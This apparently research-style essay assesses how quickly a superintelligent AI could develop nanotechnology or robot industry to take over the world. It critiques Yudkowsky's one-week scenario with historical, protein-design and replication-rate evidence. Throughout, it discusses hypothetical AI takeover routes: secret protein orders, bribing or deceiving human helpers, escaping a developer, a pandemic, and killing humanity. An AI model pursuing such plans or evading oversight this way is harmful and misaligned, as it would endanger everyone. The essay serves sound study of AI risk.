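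How much this saves depends on why the rounds are necessary. If each design has a one in ten chance of working, an AI that tries them one after another needs ten rounds on average, or fifty days. If it orders ten designs on the same day, it has about a 65% chance that at least one works within the first five days. That calculation assumes the designs fail independently. If the AI has misunderstood something that all ten rely on, all ten will fail. When each step depends on the result of the last, preparing for every outcome of ten successive yes-or-no tests takes 1,024 versions.

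A more promising suggestion from the same page is to build equipment that runs the experiments faster, so that not every round has to go through the post. Suppose the AI needs three five-day rounds to get a first working device, which then lets it run another 97 rounds at an hour each. The hundred rounds take about 19 days instead of 500, and f rises to about 0.998. The AI could therefore keep to the chapter's timetable without getting everything right the first time, but only if it needed about one slow round before the first useful device. Whether an AI could manage with so few depends on how much it can work out without testing.

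Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as a case of clever people removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The researchers finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. The project is a good example of fast tools arriving late, but the time saved was modest, since finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is a speedup of about 1.15. The researchers were thinking at human speed during the first eleven years, so an AI might have needed far fewer, but we can't tell from the project's history how many.

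### "I'm not that smart"

Yudkowsky presents the one-week plan as "one imaginable fast pathway", not a forecast. Before describing it, he warns that every detail added to a story makes the whole story less probable, even though people often find the detailed version more convincing. Afterwards he adds that the scenario is only something he thought of, and that with 19,500 years to consider the matter he might find a better way. He says he isn't smart enough to know what that would be, but the AI might pay for a faster courier or combine existing technologies in a way nobody has tried.

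These hedges mostly point towards a shorter time. If the plan works, a smarter planner could only improve on it, so a week is an upper limit. But if the first batch of proteins does nothing useful, that limit no longer holds, leaving only the more general claim that a superintelligence would find *some* fast route.

Yudkowsky supports the general claim with a comparison to computer security. An intruder combines several weak vulnerabilities to get full control of a system and, when one path is blocked, tries another. The comparison accurately describes how a capable planner behaves, but it makes the search look faster than it would be. An intruder often learns within seconds that an attack has failed. An AI that orders physical materials, at five days a round, would lose a hundred days to twenty failed attempts in a row.

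### Being first

The one-week timetable supports the chapter's larger argument about a possible *first-mover effect*, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence. One such threshold is the point at which an AI's self-improvements lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. If this effect exists, Yudkowsky argues, somebody has to build an AI with safe goals on the first try, before anyone else builds one to a lower standard.

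The alternative, which he calls a majoritarian strategy, relies on most developers behaving well. Researchers might learn from each other's successes, for example, and legislators might penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Such a strategy can survive a few bad actors, unless a single one can cause a global catastrophe.

A week of waiting fits this argument, and a longer wait could too. Suppose two AIs both want rapid infrastructure, and the second starts thirty days after the first. If each needs ten five-day rounds, the first finishes on day 50 and the second on day 80. As with Bostrom's two projects, the first keeps its lead and has thirty days alone with the new technology, just as it would if each needed only one round.

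Longer plans make a lead less secure, because the rival has more chances to find a shorter plan. Suppose each round takes five days and the rival starts thirty days late. If the leader needs a hundred rounds, it finishes on day 500, and a rival that needs only 93 finishes on day 495 and wins. In the ten-round race, the rival would have to finish in three rounds to win. In the one-round race it cannot win, because the leader finishes on day 5, before the rival starts.

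People can also intervene during the wait. Yudkowsky writes that by the time human neurons finish thinking "I should do something", humanity has already lost, but on his own account this applies once the AI has rapid infrastructure. Before then, the AI depends on orders, payments and at least one human helper, any of which could give it away. It has to keep them secret for five days in the short version and for more than a year in the long one.

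His own example of a first mover shows that the effect depends little on speed. Humans got slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. This took a very long time, but chimpanzees weren't catching up and couldn't have stopped us. So an AI could take years and still be a first mover, as long as no rival overtook it and nobody shut it down.

The advice to get the first powerful AI right would still hold after a long delay for another reason. Yudkowsky says that majoritarian strategies need decades of work, so 500 days would be hardly any better for them than five. A government with a plan ready might do a lot in sixteen months, but a movement that still had to persuade the public and then the legislature would be far too late. The advice therefore holds even at an f of 0.954, but only if the AI can also get through those sixteen months without interference.

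Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know that the effect is real. He says he can't calculate how quickly an AI's intelligence would grow and declines to give narrow confidence intervals, though in his opinion sharp jumps are most likely. He also argues from caution that plans made for slow-growing AIs fail catastrophically if there turns out to be a first mover, whereas people who prepare for a first mover can change course if growth is slow. This argument only requires the fast scenario to be plausible. Its weakness is the assumption that people could change course, since a strategy that takes decades is hard to begin late.

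### From a week to a single second

Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In his account, an AI gets access to the internet, emails designs to a commercial laboratory, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins the laboratory sends back. The proteins form a first-stage factory that builds the nanomachines. These copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed, and strike at a set time, and everyone dies "within the same second".

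That second is the only duration in the passage, and it covers only the attack. Yudkowsky doesn't say how long the AI spends beforehand on designing, ordering, building and spreading the machines, so the total is unknown and f can't be calculated. The preparation might take a week or two years without changing the attack itself. This version relies on secrecy, whereas the chapter relied on speed, so physical delays weaken it much less.

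Other passages in *AGI Ruin* suggest how long an AI might have. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He also worries about a competitor who is six months behind. Both figures concern the deadline for human developers, but a hostile AI would face the same rivals. Two years allows 146 five-day rounds, and six months allows about 36. The hundred-round plan would take 500 days, which is far too long for a one-week takeover but fits within the two years.

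*AGI Ruin* also answers an old criticism of the first step, which was that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. Yudkowsky notes that critics have raised this less often since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He has a point, but the AI in the chapter must also design new proteins that play specific parts in a complicated chemical process. Faster thinking could already shorten this design step, so progress on it makes the scenario more believable but does not reduce the time the courier takes.

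Yudkowsky and Soares are even less specific in their latest version, the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They guess that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, because the problem seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing phase to be "all that long". Their phrase "mere months" refers to the lead of an AI that already has the technology and could use it to destroy its competitors, not to the time needed to develop it. They add that the guess isn't critical to their case, and the takeover story in the book doesn't involve atomically precise manufacturing.

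### An estimate that nobody has made

Twenty years after the draft, no careful estimate has replaced the one-week figure. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI observes that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to produce things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. That is much slower than Yudkowsky's timetable, and enough time for 73 to 146 five-day rounds.

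Yudkowsky relies in *AGI Ruin* on existing work about whether such machines are possible. Epoch AI defends this kind of work, which it calls exploratory engineering, with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. He was right about the physics, but nobody could have used his equation to predict how many engines would explode in those years. Similarly, Drexler's calculations about nanotechnology may show what finished machines could do, but they don't show how many attempts would fail before one worked.

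Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. It asks, for instance, how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if the AIs worked a hundred times faster than people. With the thirty-year baseline and five-day rounds used above, the work would take about 115 days with one round, 159 with ten and 605 with a hundred. At that speed the AI spends most of the one-round plan thinking, so nine extra rounds lengthen the plan by less than half. At a million times human speed, the same nine rounds make it about ten times as long.

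## Whether the design would work without repeated experiments

The one-week timetable leaves time to make only one batch of proteins, so the AI's first batch has to work. In *Contra EY*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Nikita Sokolsky (2022) objects that Yudkowsky never states this assumption. Human inventors need a great deal of trial and error, and Sokolsky expects an AI to need it too, and to depend on "imperfect human hands" for its experiments until it has machines of its own.

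*AGI Ruin* gives no timetable for the preparation, and Sokolsky infers from it only that humanity would have too little time to react. The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which gives a figure of one week, whereas Sokolsky estimates at least thirty years.

### Where the thirty years come from

Sokolsky begins with very fast projects. Lockheed designed and built the P-80, an American jet fighter, in 143 days. Apollo 8 went from proposal to launch in 134 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Sokolsky sets these cases aside because the engineers built on decades of earlier work. Someone who wants to build a self-copying molecular machine is in a position closer to that of the Wright brothers, so Sokolsky turns to technologies that were new.

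| Technology | Period Sokolsky counts | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The Wright brothers' first work to mass manufacture | 27 |
| Submarine | The *Nautilus* of 1800 to the *Hunley* of 1863 | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis in 1984 to mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device to useful commercial product | At least 30 |
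| Digital photography | Development until it overtook film on cost and quality | About 30 |

Sokolsky concludes from these cases that an AI, however clever, would also need thirty years or more. Sokolsky doesn't mention an accelerable fraction, but the conclusion implies that f is zero, because an AI that thinks arbitrarily fast would take as long as humans do. The point about human hands is a good reason to think f is below one, but f is zero only if faster thinking could not have saved even a month of those thirty years.

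The historical record doesn't support that. A commenter on *Contra EY* pointed out that nobody was pressing for submarines during much of the period, and suggested counting from when people began to work on a problem deliberately. Robert Fulton offered his submarine, the *Nautilus*, to France and then to Britain, but neither navy adopted it. The forty years counted for the atomic bomb begin in 1905, but chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the bomb followed in under seven years. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for her work on mRNA, spent years failing to win grants for it.

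Some of the end points are also too late. Digital cameras worked long before they beat film on price, and an AI that needs only one working machine doesn't have to make it commercially competitive. Factories built tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War, roughly a decade before the date Sokolsky gives for mass manufacture.

The baseline should exclude years in which nobody worked on the problem. Suppose a technology took thirty years, of which ten were idle, ten were spent thinking, and ten were spent building and testing. The baseline is the twenty years a determined team would need at human speed, so f is 0.5. An instant thinker would still need the ten years of building and testing.

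Commenters gave other reasons to expect an AI to be faster. Many inventions had to wait for better materials or enough trained people, and an AI would start with far more knowledge than the inventors in Sokolsky's table had. One commenter could imagine an AI that appeared in 1760 taking eighty years to establish itself. It would have to work out physics by experiment, but the commenter thought its bigger obstacle would be the lack of computing power to expand into. A modern AI can start with knowledge of atoms and quantum mechanics, in a world full of computers.

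Sokolsky's figure still has some merit. Work on the bomb went quickly after 1942 because the American government paid for it and put more than 100,000 people to work. An AI acting in secret would have no such budget, and faster thinking might not shorten the time needed to raise the money quietly. Another commenter was about right in saying that an AI with human cooperation should greatly improve on the speed of human research, but that the need for secrecy might be a big constraint.

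Sokolsky also argues that research is getting harder, citing economists who found that keeping computer chips improving at the old rate takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. This argument against a fast AI is weaker than it looks, because such an AI could supply far more research effort. The required effort grew by about 6.8% a year, so an AI supplying 10,000 times today's effort could make well over a century's worth of progress before it slowed to the present pace. However, the economists count laboratories and equipment as part of research effort, and the AI would have to multiply those as well.

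At the other extreme, one commenter seriously doubted that humanity would last more than a year after the release of an AI with the planning ability of most accountants. If thirty years is the right baseline, finishing within a year requires an f of at least 0.967, compared with Sokolsky's zero. Neither of them bases the figure on a list of steps and how long each would take.

Sokolsky doesn't think the delay would save anyone. In the forecast that ends the essay, the AI spends decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains and experiments, then kills them when it no longer needs them. This takeover has an f close to zero, and it succeeds because people trust the AI for thirty years.

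### Placing two carbon atoms

Averages over submarines and cameras are weak evidence about molecular machines. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked at what researchers had managed to build. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name in *AGI Ruin* for tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. The earliest use of the phrase that titotal found was in a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The nearest real research is on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, in which a tool pushes atoms into place to build a diamond-like structure.

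The Nanofactory Collaboration began working on this in the early 2000s. It hoped to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members were theorists. One of their papers, which titotal describes in detail, deals with a single step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and is then withdrawn.

This is hard because a tool that small can't grip its load by friction. It has to form a chemical bond with the carbon atoms and then break that bond at the right moment. The theorists calculated that lowering the carbon onto the surface would release energy, but that pulling the tool back would require more energy if the carbon stayed behind than if it came away with the tool. In simulation, a tool tipped with germanium succeeded 20% of the time, and one tipped with silicon never did. A later paper, using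 a more advanced simulation, reported a 100% success rate for the germanium tool, which titotal finds hard to believe.

An experiment could have settled the matter, but the project had only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months, the team had a few poor images of a diamond surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether the carbon atoms had landed. The team turned to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch on it, but never placed the two carbon atoms on diamond.

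Other groups have done better with other materials. Researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up a molecule and puts it down somewhere else. Biologists have folded DNA into boxes and flasks and used a DNA device against tumours in mice. titotal considers this DNA work the most promising direction.

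Moriarty said "we are a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. He noted that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure in the 33 years since researchers first moved a single atom. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

All this is good evidence that the work is difficult for people, but much weaker evidence about whether it can be done. One underfunded collaboration tried one very awkward material, and its only experimental team gave up on diamond within a year. titotal doesn't claim to have shown nanofactories are impossible. Yudkowsky's scenario also begins with proteins instead of microscope tips, and living cells already build working machines out of proteins. titotal asks how a floppy protein machine would stop diamond-building tools from sticking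 to each other. That is a problem for an AI that builds with diamond, but an AI might choose another material.

The Nottingham episode is more direct evidence about f. Blunt tips and a surface that was hard to see caused the delay, and a faster mind would have had to wait for the same tips. But some of the trouble was foreseeable. In a 2004 debate, years before the experiments, Moriarty warned that even the simplest step was close to impossible in practice, because he had watched molecules stick to his tips instead of moving where he wanted them. An AI that had read him carefully might never have started on diamond. Reading about failed experiments can therefore replace some physical rounds, but only in areas where someone has already tried and failed.

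titotal expects AI to speed up the work, but points out that somebody would still have to order parts and prepare samples, and that the best simulations take days or weeks even on supercomputers. Another forum commenter thought it unlikely that AI would speed up nanotechnology more than tenfold, which corresponds to an f of at most 0.9. If so, the work would take an AI at least six years instead of titotal's sixty.

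### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argues that a much better mind would need far fewer experiments because it would learn more from each. In an extreme example from *That Alien Message*, he writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would already be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

In a second essay from 2023, titotal tested that claim and rejected it, arguing that the pictures don't contain the necessary information and that far simpler theories explain them just as well. A rough calculation shows how small the relevant effect is. At thirty frames a second, the first three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, during which an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by around one part in a billion. Over two centimetres, that correction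 is a small fraction of the width of an atom, while one pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre.

Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. A mind that worked through all the reasonably simple theories of physics might well consider it. But the nanotechnology plan requires more than identifying plausible theories. If an AI has two theories of how its proteins will behave in the beaker, and they call for different designs, it must either build for both theories or run a test.

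An AI planning a takeover would also have much more information than three video frames. One commenter on titotal's essay wrote that it could examine every published result more closely than any human could, notice patterns too complicated for people, find mathematical shortcuts, and look for special cases in which the calculations become easy. Another, who runs a company trying to develop nanotechnology, replied that there is very little data on this subject. Many published experiments can't be repeated, and an AI that can't run experiments has no way of knowing which ones to believe.

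In the same discussion, a commenter who favoured the optimistic view proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, think for a billion years. They have limited computing power and can run practically no experiments. The commenter was unsure whether they could design working nanotechnology but put the chance at perhaps 40%, and added that a superintelligence would be more capable still.

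That number gives the one-week timetable less support than it may seem to. In Yudkowsky's week the AI has about 19,200 subjective years, while the imaginary team of 10,000 people thinks for roughly 50,000 times as long and still fails more often than not. To succeed in a week, the AI would have to be a much better thinker than the people on that team. The commenter, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about how quickly AI will improve, doesn't think the answer matters much, because they expect weaker AIs to make humanity obsolete before one this powerful exists.

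The head of the nanotechnology company thought the team would have no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back, where even a billion years of thought wouldn't help. The comparison is a little unfair, because quantum mechanics determines how molecules behave, while no law of physics determines the number of fingers. But the team lacks the computing power to work out the consequences of quantum mechanics.

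### Designs that are easy to predict

Simulation could in principle replace many rounds of physical experiments. Sokolsky doubts it would, because the AI would need to simulate matter both accurately and efficiently, and many such problems belong to a class with no known efficient general method.

Chemists' standard method for very accurate calculations on small molecules needs computing that grows with about the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation about 128 times longer. A computer a million times faster could handle molecules only about seven times as large in the same time. If an AI had to check its whole design this way, even an enormous thinking speedup would save it few experiments.

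But an AI doesn't have to simulate everything, and I think this is where the optimists have their best argument.

A commenter on *Contra EY* suggested that an AI would avoid proteins whose behaviour was hard to predict. It could build its machine from many simple, well-understood pieces, which would make the machine bulkier and less efficient but more likely to work. Human engineers do the same when they build a bridge from standard girders. A problem that is intractable in general can still have many easy cases, and a designer can choose to work only with those.

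Predicting how a protein folds has no known efficient general method in the standard mathematical models, yet AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many real proteins very well. Sokolsky objected in 2022 that it gave only one stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts both the groups and the attached molecules, so most of that objection is out of date.

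AlphaFold is a less helpful example for the argument that an AI could do without experiments, because it relied on experiments other people had already done. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had spent about half a century working out. An AI designing new protein machines could use the same data, but nobody has compiled a similar dataset for self-copying molecular factories.

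### Eleven per cent

Better evidence about design came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The protein company Onava made and tested them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target.

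At that rate, a machine made of several new parts is very unlikely to work. Suppose each of five parts has an 11% chance of working, and the AI tests none of them before assembling the machine. The chance that all five work is 0.11⁵, or about 1.6 in 100,000.

| Chance that one part works | Chance that all 5 work | Chance that all 50 work |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.0016% | Practically zero |
| 70% | 17% | About 2 in 100 million |
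| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the parts fail independently. If the same misunderstanding tends to spoil all five parts, avoiding it makes all five more likely to work. In the extreme case, where the parts always succeed or fail together, the chance that the machine works rises to 11%, so the first attempt would still fail about nine times in ten.

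Success rates also vary widely with the task. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 hits for the easiest of the five targets and one for the hardest. 凤凰网 reports that when the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, 66% to 70% of the results bound. That fits the suggestion that an AI should stay close to what it can predict, though it would have less to copy when designing a machine unlike anything in nature.

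The share of designed proteins that bind to their targets is rising. Before 2023, designers often had to screen thousands of proteins to find a few that bound. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, then reached a reported rate of 19%. GPT-6.2's rate of 10.9% is lower, though for different targets, so those two figures don't show an improvement. But an unreleased OpenAI model has since outperformed RFdiffusion on a computer-based test of protein design, meeting the requirements 43.7% of the time compared with RFdiffusion's 27.8%. An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably do better still.

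It would have to do much better to finish in one round, because a part must do more than bind. oaoage notes that tests of stability and biological activity come later. A part of a molecular factory must also move correctly and fit the other parts.

A single round of testing helps a great deal, however. If the AI orders thirty versions of each of the five parts and has them all tested at once, it has about an 86% chance of finding at least one working version of every part, even at an 11% success rate. It can then assemble the machine in a second round. At five days a round, that takes ten days, which misses the one-week deadline but is far less than thirty years. The 86% figure is too high if one part is as difficult as the hardest of OpenAI's targets. If the company tested the same number of designs for each target, the hardest had a success rate of about 1.6%, and the AI would need more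 than 200 versions of that part for a similar chance of finding one that worked.

Parallel testing works here because the AI can test the parts separately. It helps less with failures that appear only when the parts are combined, since the AI can't start looking for those until it has the parts. Each such failure adds at least one more round, and the number of these failures can't be estimated from the binding experiments.

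### Routes that nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still answer that the AI would find another way, because people are poor judges of what a smarter mind could invent. A scholar in 1600 who correctly saw no way to build a flying machine with the tools of the time would have been wrong to conclude that flight was impossible. titotal answered a version of this argument by pointing out that someone in 1600 who said flying machines were at least a hundred years away would have been correct.

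Both points are sound, and they concern different claims. Human experts' failure to find a route is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when few of them have looked. It is somewhat better evidence that no short route exists, but the experts worked at human speed, and an AI could search far more designs.

Epoch AI suggests a way to reason about AIs much smarter than humans without guessing their ideas. If a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it at least as quickly, whatever methods they used. The time the expert-level AIs would need is therefore an upper limit, and people could work it out from experiments and equipment they already understand. This doesn't show how much faster the smarter AIs would be.

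Epoch AI compares trying to predict a superintelligence to a beginner's attempt to predict a chess grandmaster's moves. The beginner can be confident that the grandmaster will win without knowing how, but can't infer from that confidence whether the game will last twenty moves or sixty. Similarly, confidence that a superintelligence would succeed isn't enough to justify the one-week timetable, which is a claim about how long success would take.

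## Building enough machines to matter

Suppose the first batch of proteins works, and a beaker now holds one machine that can copy itself. It weighs about a picogram (a trillionth of a gram), roughly the mass of a bacterium. An AI couldn't take over the world with one machine that small, so it would need to make many more. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter covers this stage in one sentence: once the AI has rapid infrastructure, further events happen on the AI's timescale.

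Faster thinking can shorten the design work. But once the design is finished, a machine can copy itself only as fast as it can collect material and energy and put the atoms in place, however fast its designer thinks.

### From a picogram to a thousand tonnes

The machines need about 70 doublings to grow from a picogram to a thousand tonnes, since that is a 10²¹-fold increase and 2⁷⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²¹. Thousandfold growth, which is more relevant to industries that already exist, takes about ten doublings.

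| Time for one doubling | 70 doublings (a picogram to 1,000 tonnes) | 10 doublings (a thousandfold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 23 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2.9 days | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 70 days | 10 days |
| 6 weeks | 8 years | 14 months |
| 1 year | 70 years | 10 years |

Some bacteria double in 20 minutes under ideal conditions. Drexler's manipulators give a rough estimate of how long a molecular machine would take to copy itself. A picogram of carbon contains about 50 billion atoms, so a one-picogram machine with a single arm that places a million atoms a second would take about 14 hours. At that rate, 70 doublings take about 41 days. A machine of the same mass with 42 such arms could copy itself every 20 minutes if it never had to wait for raw materials.

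A good designer can therefore save a lot of time before the copying starts. If an AI finds a design that copies itself in 20 minutes rather than a day, the growth takes about a day instead of ten weeks. After that, faster thinking doesn't shorten the growth. To an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human, the remaining 23 hours would last about 2,700 subjective years. A day is still much too short for a government to respond, which is what Yudkowsky's argument requires, but seventy days would be a more serious problem for the argument.

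The growth would be hard to notice at first. After 35 of the 70 doublings, all the machines together would weigh 34 milligrams, a little more than a grain of rice. If the AI could start with a gram of working machines from the laboratory, it would skip the first 40 doublings.

Nothing keeps doubling for long. The descendants of one bacterium, doubling every 20 minutes, would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of food. A growing mass of machines would likewise have to bring in material and get rid of heat.

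### The parts a machine can't make

The arithmetic also assumes that the machines make all their own parts. The economist Robin Hanson thinks futurists assume this self-sufficiency far too easily. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from his 2008 argument with Yudkowsky about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

In a post called "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson objects to the popular picture of nanotechnology as a fridge-sized appliance that makes anything on the spot. Big central plants are often cheaper, because output grows with a plant's volume while the cost of its machinery grows more like its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only four times as much. Local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, and Hanson doesn't claim to know which kind will prevail. But he tells Yudkowsky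 that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build what it needs undetected.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI with better than human social skills could come up with bribes and cover stories, and that most laboratories order their proteins from outside suppliers, so one more order wouldn't raise any alarm. Hanson replied that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why more would be needed, given that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are fairly general factories and can replicate themselves. Hanson said he was only highlighting how much intelligence this assumed, since an AI in a week-old box would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

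Neither the cover story nor the ribosome example settled the matter. A cover story can hide an order, but it doesn't supply machinery. Ribosomes are copied inside cells, which provide the energy, ingredients and instructions. Yudkowsky had himself written five days earlier, in "Total Nano Domination", that biology makes self-replication look easier than it is, because evolution builds it into everything.

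In the same post he points out that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory might make 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip. If 1% of a thousand tonnes of machinery has to come from outside, the AI must buy ten tonnes of parts, and its machines can multiply only as fast as those parts arrive. Machines that could otherwise double their number in 20 minutes would take more than three months if they had to wait that long for chips.

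A group would need more than fully self-replicating machines to take over. Yudkowsky cites a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some kinds of replicating machine could spread through the Earth in two days, and considers whether a week's lead would therefore be enough. He objects that the leading group would also need weapons, surveillance or some other means of governing, which somebody would have to design. Its rivals would still have their nuclear missiles, and might have cruder machines of their own.

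The value of a week's lead also depends on the doubling time. If two rivals' machines double in number every day, the rival that starts a week earlier has 128 times as many. If they double every year, it has 1.3% more.

An AI would have an advantage over Yudkowsky's human groups because designing weapons is mostly thinking. It would still have to find the faults in its designs. Yudkowsky's one complaint about Drexler's engineering was that it assumed broken parts would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

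### Taking over a factory

An AI without molecular machines would have to start with ordinary factories. Sokolsky's *Contra EY* quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who objects to the common idea that an AI could "just" hack a factory and have it make something else. According to the commenter, no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products, and somebody has to physically adjust the machinery before it can make others. People also bring in the raw materials, move unfinished work between the automated lines, and test or assemble the products. 3D printers don't solve the problem, since they can make only certain shapes from certain materials, and the parts usually need finishing and assembly.

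So the AI first needs a new kind of factory that it can reconfigure and run over a network, and people would have to build it with today's equipment. The commenter estimates that a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to get from raw materials to the end of the production line. Manufacturers make the same chips all the time, so customers seldom notice the delay until demand jumps. A superintelligence could presumably speed this up, and the commenter asks whether it would cut the wait to ten weeks or to one. Either way, it would need faster machines, which take time to build. If an AI had to go through ten generations of machinery and wait 14 weeks for a new chip each time, the chips alone would take 2.7 years.

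An AI could also buy the factory, outbid its customers, or persuade its owners to cooperate. The commenter replies that this makes little difference, because the new owner still has to wait while workers retool the production lines.

That is true of new products, but much less so of things the factory already makes. A lead time of 14 weeks doesn't stop a rich buyer from getting chips that are due to come off the line tomorrow. An AI that designs its plan around standard chips, motors and robots can avoid much of the delay, just as the builder in the first section saved time by ordering a different concrete. But it is then limited to what people already know how to make.

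Some of the other delays are not physically necessary either. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that with massive demand and unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China. Equivalent projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. An AI that could get permits quickly and pay for extra crews might save more than a year on a Western factory. Those figures assume human managers, so a better planner might build faster still, but they are not evidence that it could build a factory in a week.

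### Ten doublings of ordinary industry

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Producing a thousand times as many, or 16 million, would take ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year.

A common estimate is that industry would take a year to double once it no longer needed human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches this figure in two ways. One compares the value of American factories and equipment with what they produce in a year. The other estimates how long a humanoid robot would have to work to pay for its own construction, including the cost of new factories. Both give roughly a year, though Forethought calls its work a rough research note.

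*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays, uses US statistics on 398 industries to calculate in more detail how fast factories, mines and machines could reproduce themselves if all their output went into making more of them. With free labour and today's operating hours, the economy would double in 1.1 years, or 1.2 years with realistic costs for the robots and computers that replace the workers.

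The first of these figures is close to a direct measure of remaining time, because it assumes that all labour is free, including thinking, and the doubling still takes more than a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds construction delays and harder mining but assumes that factories run around the clock, which gives a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years. A later part of the paper assumes the best existing production methods, which shortens the doubling time to four to eight months. At that pace, ten doublings would take between three and seven years. Today's economy couldn't start that fast because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, and changing over would take several years.

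Better designs could shorten the later doublings. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would then take between two and seven and a half years. Forethought thinks the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because small things are quicker to build than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Forethought doubts that anything so simple could rebuild a whole economy.

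Denain and Rivière give more cautious estimates for the next few years. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. One obstacle is the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière leave out both superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, so their figures are probably too low for an AI that has everyone's cooperation.

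An AI that people don't trust is in a much worse position, because nobody can hide the construction of 16 million robots, or of the mines and power stations they would need. The AI must either have people's trust while it builds them or wait until people can no longer stop it.

### Three years for Sable

The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) combines the two. SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes what happens after a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable.

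| Stage | Time in the story | What Sable depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight test on hard mathematics problems | 16 hours | Galvanic's computers |
| Escape, then gathering money, helpers and access to laboratories | About five months | Diverted computers and people it pays or deceives |
| A pandemic that kills 10% of humanity | Six months | Human workers in almost every industry |
| Robots replace more and more workers | About two years | The surviving workers |
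| Superintelligence, then the first molecular factories | About a week | Androids, other machines and the remaining people |

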